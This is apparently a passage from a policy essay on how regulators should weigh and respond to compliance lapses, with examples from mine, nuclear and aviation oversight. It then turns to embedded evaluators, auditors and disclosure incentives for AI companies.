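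Auditors found that some of the plans mines wrote to avoid a pattern notice from MSHA seemed to be "a perfunctory exercise", because a mine could gain time by submitting any plan, however thin. Under current policy, according to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV) Procedures Summary*, a corrective programme can delay or avert a notice if it has reduced serious violations.

Requiring results is a good reply to the objection but doesn't fully answer it. Mines can track their position with a monthly online tool from MSHA. The Department of Labor (2024) announced that no mine had met the criteria in the latest screening. The worst mines may have become safer, or they may have learned to stay just below the thresholds. The tool is still useful, since a mine that keeps its serious violations below 50 by fixing its hazards has done what MSHA wants. A target does least harm when the cheapest way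 to meet it is to do the safety work. Filing dates don't meet that condition, because hiring a clerk is nearly always cheaper than repairing a plant.

Overseers can also compare a sample of records with the equipment they describe, and vary the sample so that operators can't prepare for it. An inspector who picks five signed valve tests and repeats them will learn more than one who checks that all 500 are signed.

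### Punishing people who own up

Overseers learn about many lapses only because the organization admits them. Boeing disclosed nine of its 16 compliance cases over parts removal, and Anthropic reported its own three-day delay. If admitting a lapse leads to a fine, organizations will admit fewer.

Suppose a company has a lapse that carries a $1 million fine and thinks the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it. Hiding the lapse has an expected cost of $100,000, while reporting it costs $1 million. The regulator can make reporting cheaper by fining reported lapses less than $100,000 or hidden ones more than $10 million.

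Aviation regulators mostly use the first approach. American pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation this way, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The NRC offers plants a similar incentive. If a plant itself identifies the problem behind a white finding, the finding does not move the plant into a higher level of oversight, though inspectors still review how the plant analysed the cause. What counts as self-identified is in dispute. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wants the NRC to include more problems, such as those that modern monitoring programmes detect (NEI (2026)). That seems fair when a plant has installed a sensor to catch a fault early, but if the definition becomes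 too broad, plants will get credit for finding problems that anyone would have noticed.

Protecting people who report lapses also makes it harder to use reported lapses as a warning sign. Organizations that admit more lapses will have longer records, so an overseer should not rank them by the number they report. Counting only lapses that someone else discovered would be fairer, if every organization gets the same scrutiny.

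### Larger hazards and vague rules

Another objection is that following up on paperwork takes inspectors away from testing equipment. The cost of a follow-up, c, should therefore include the harm from problems the inspector would otherwise have found. If a day of testing relief valves prevents more harm than a day of chasing late reports, the overseer should test the valves, even if chasing the reports would be worthwhile on its own.

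Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to concentrate on the most significant issues and reduce unnecessary burden. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports that a reform approved in March 2026, combined with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC says its proposed changes to the screening of very minor findings affect only how it documents them, and that plants must still correct the violations.

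MSHA makes a similar argument for narrowing its focus, saying that violations of a small number of standards account for most deaths and serious injuries in mines. Some of that pattern may arise because, after a death, inspectors look for violations that could explain it. Still, a missing conveyor guard is a more plausible cause of death than a missing signature.

The NRC's patterns consist mostly of green (least serious) findings, so recording fewer of them leaves less data to show that a plant is getting worse. As a compromise that takes little work, overseers could log minor lapses without investigating each one and review the totals once or twice a year.

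When a rule is vague, critics and companies can disagree about whether a lapse happened at all. The dispute over Claude Mythos was about what "publicly deployed" meant. An overseer who penalizes a company under the stricter reading encourages companies to write even vaguer promises. It's better to treat the first dispute as a reason to clarify the rule and keep penalties for later breaches. If a company refuses to say what its rule means, or always adopts the lenient reading after missing a deadline, that is more worrying than the original ambiguity.

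### A question, an inspection, a fine or a halt

Follow-ups range from taking a few minutes of someone's time to closing a plant. The table applies the decision rule to three responses in the hypothetical industry, assuming that a failure costs $20 million. The costs and the shares of failures prevented are invented.

| Response | Cost | Share of failures prevented | Expected saving if the operator had a lapse | Expected saving if it had none |
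|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | $500 | 1% | $7,800 | $2,300 |
| Targeted inspection | $100,000 | 25% | $196,000 | $58,000 |
| One-month halt | $5 million | 50% | $392,000 | $115,000 |

On these figures, the overseer should question every operator, inspect only those with a lapse, and halt none. A halt would be justified only if the operator had more than a 50% chance of failing, and no paperwork lapse is nearly strong enough evidence of that. Direct evidence of danger, such as a failed pressure test, might be.

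Asking about a lapse also helps the overseer decide whether to inspect. Suppose the overseer asks all 306 operators with a lapse to produce the missing document within a week, and that half of the 12 that will fail can't do it, along with a tenth of the other 294. About 35 operators then miss the deadline, and 6 of them will fail. Their chance of failing is about 17%, compared with 3.9% for all 306. An overseer with a limited budget should inspect those 35 first.

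The NRC had a success with this approach when it asked one plant to investigate whether its radiation-protection staff were afraid to raise safety concerns. The plant found that they were and acted quickly, and a later inspection found that the problem was gone. McKenna counts this as a fix made before the department's performance declined, although nobody can know whether it would have.

The table omits fines because their effect depends on why lapses and failures are linked. If the link is due entirely to a common cause, fining lateness prevents no failures, and r is zero. A separate reason to fine operators that repeatedly fail to file is that overseers need the documents. A regulator that never receives valve-test reports can't see which valves are failing. This reason holds even if lateness predicts nothing, but it supports fines for withholding information much more strongly than fines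 for delivering it three days late.

### Which lapses deserve more concern

Repeated lapses are informative if the operator has had a fair chance to fix the problem. Ten late reports caused by one broken email address amount to a single lapse. A lapse that recurs after the operator promised to correct it is more serious, as with Boeing's removal records, because it suggests that the operator can't make a correction last. Overseers should also allow for the number of duties each operator has.

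Slow correction of problems is one of the best-supported warning signs. In the NRC data, six findings about failing to find and fix problems were associated with about the same risk of decline as 14 findings about human performance. The survey of 62 chemical sites is consistent with this. But overseers can use this sign only if they check whether the correction happened. Safety+Health's *DOL OIG finds 'significant weaknesses' in MSHA's violations process* describes an audit of more than 700,000 mine violations, in which auditors found that MSHA had not verified corrections until after they were due.

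An overseer should change its response as soon as it finds concealment. The NRC handles deliberate violations and violations that interfere with its oversight separately from its colour grades, because their direct effect on a plant's risk doesn't fully reflect how serious they are. If a company hides one record, an overseer can no longer trust the others, including those that look perfect. Delay alone isn't concealment, so an overseer should ask for a late record before assuming the company has hidden it.

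The last feature is whether a safeguard depends on the missing step, as the door-plug inspection depended on Boeing's removal record. An overseer can often judge this by asking who would have used the document and what they would have done with it. If nobody would have read it, the lapse matters little, though the overseer might question why the rule exists. One late document that a safety check depends on deserves a faster response than 20 that nobody uses.

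### Overseeing AI companies

Overseers have little need to use paperwork lapses to choose which leading AI companies to inspect, because there are few such companies and a serious failure at one could be very costly. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and a $1 million evaluation would reduce that chance by a tenth. Evaluating every company every year is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $500 million. Anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe already believes the cost could be far higher. Nuclear regulators take this approach, stationing resident inspectors at every reactor. Lapses can then help inspectors on site decide what to look at first.

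AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

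Embedded evaluators could settle several of the disputes about missed commitments. For example, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal files could find out in a day whether the company had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, if the agreed scope covered that question.

Unlike the NRC, METR and the other evaluators have no power to order companies to do anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She thinks companies should also have to fix the problems that evaluators find, and that without clear responsibilities the work could become a "checkbox exercise". The nuclear record supports her, since the NRC, even with its legal powers, repeatedly identified weak plants without getting them to improve. OpenAI supports a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act,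 that would make embedded evaluators mandatory.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted common deadlines in December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord behind the deadlines is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and no date has been set for the audits to finish.

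Overseers will, for once, be able to compare several companies on the same duties with the same deadlines, but they probably won't learn much from it. With only six companies, chance could easily explain any link with later incidents, and because everyone will be watching, even a careless company is likely to sign a contract with an auditor by 31 December. If one signs on 3 January, an overseer should ask why, then move on to the auditor's terms, which matter more: whether the auditor can see internal models and test logs, who can edit its report, and what happens if it finds something wrong.

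Auditors also need to examine the reasoning in safety documents, not only whether procedures were followed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that remit could approve a risk report that was on time but poorly reasoned, much as QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. The policy also provides for outside experts to review the reasoning in Risk Reports, but this is mandatory only if Anthropic's oversight trust requests it, or if a report is both heavily redacted and about models that can automate AI research.

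Under the same policy, staff who notice lapses can report them to more than one person, including an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, even unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public, but it doesn't have to. Keeping minor reports private is reasonable, because staff will report more if each slip isn't made public. An embedded evaluator could read these reports in confidence and check whether problems recur and how long they take to fix.

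California's attorney general has to balance the same incentives when enforcing SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Seeking the maximum for every late document would punish the companies that admit the most lapses, and $1 million is too little to pressure the largest developers into disclosing theirs. The attorney general could instead seek a small penalty or none when a company promptly discloses and corrects a late document, and save the largest penalties for false statements, unreported incidents and skipped assessments.
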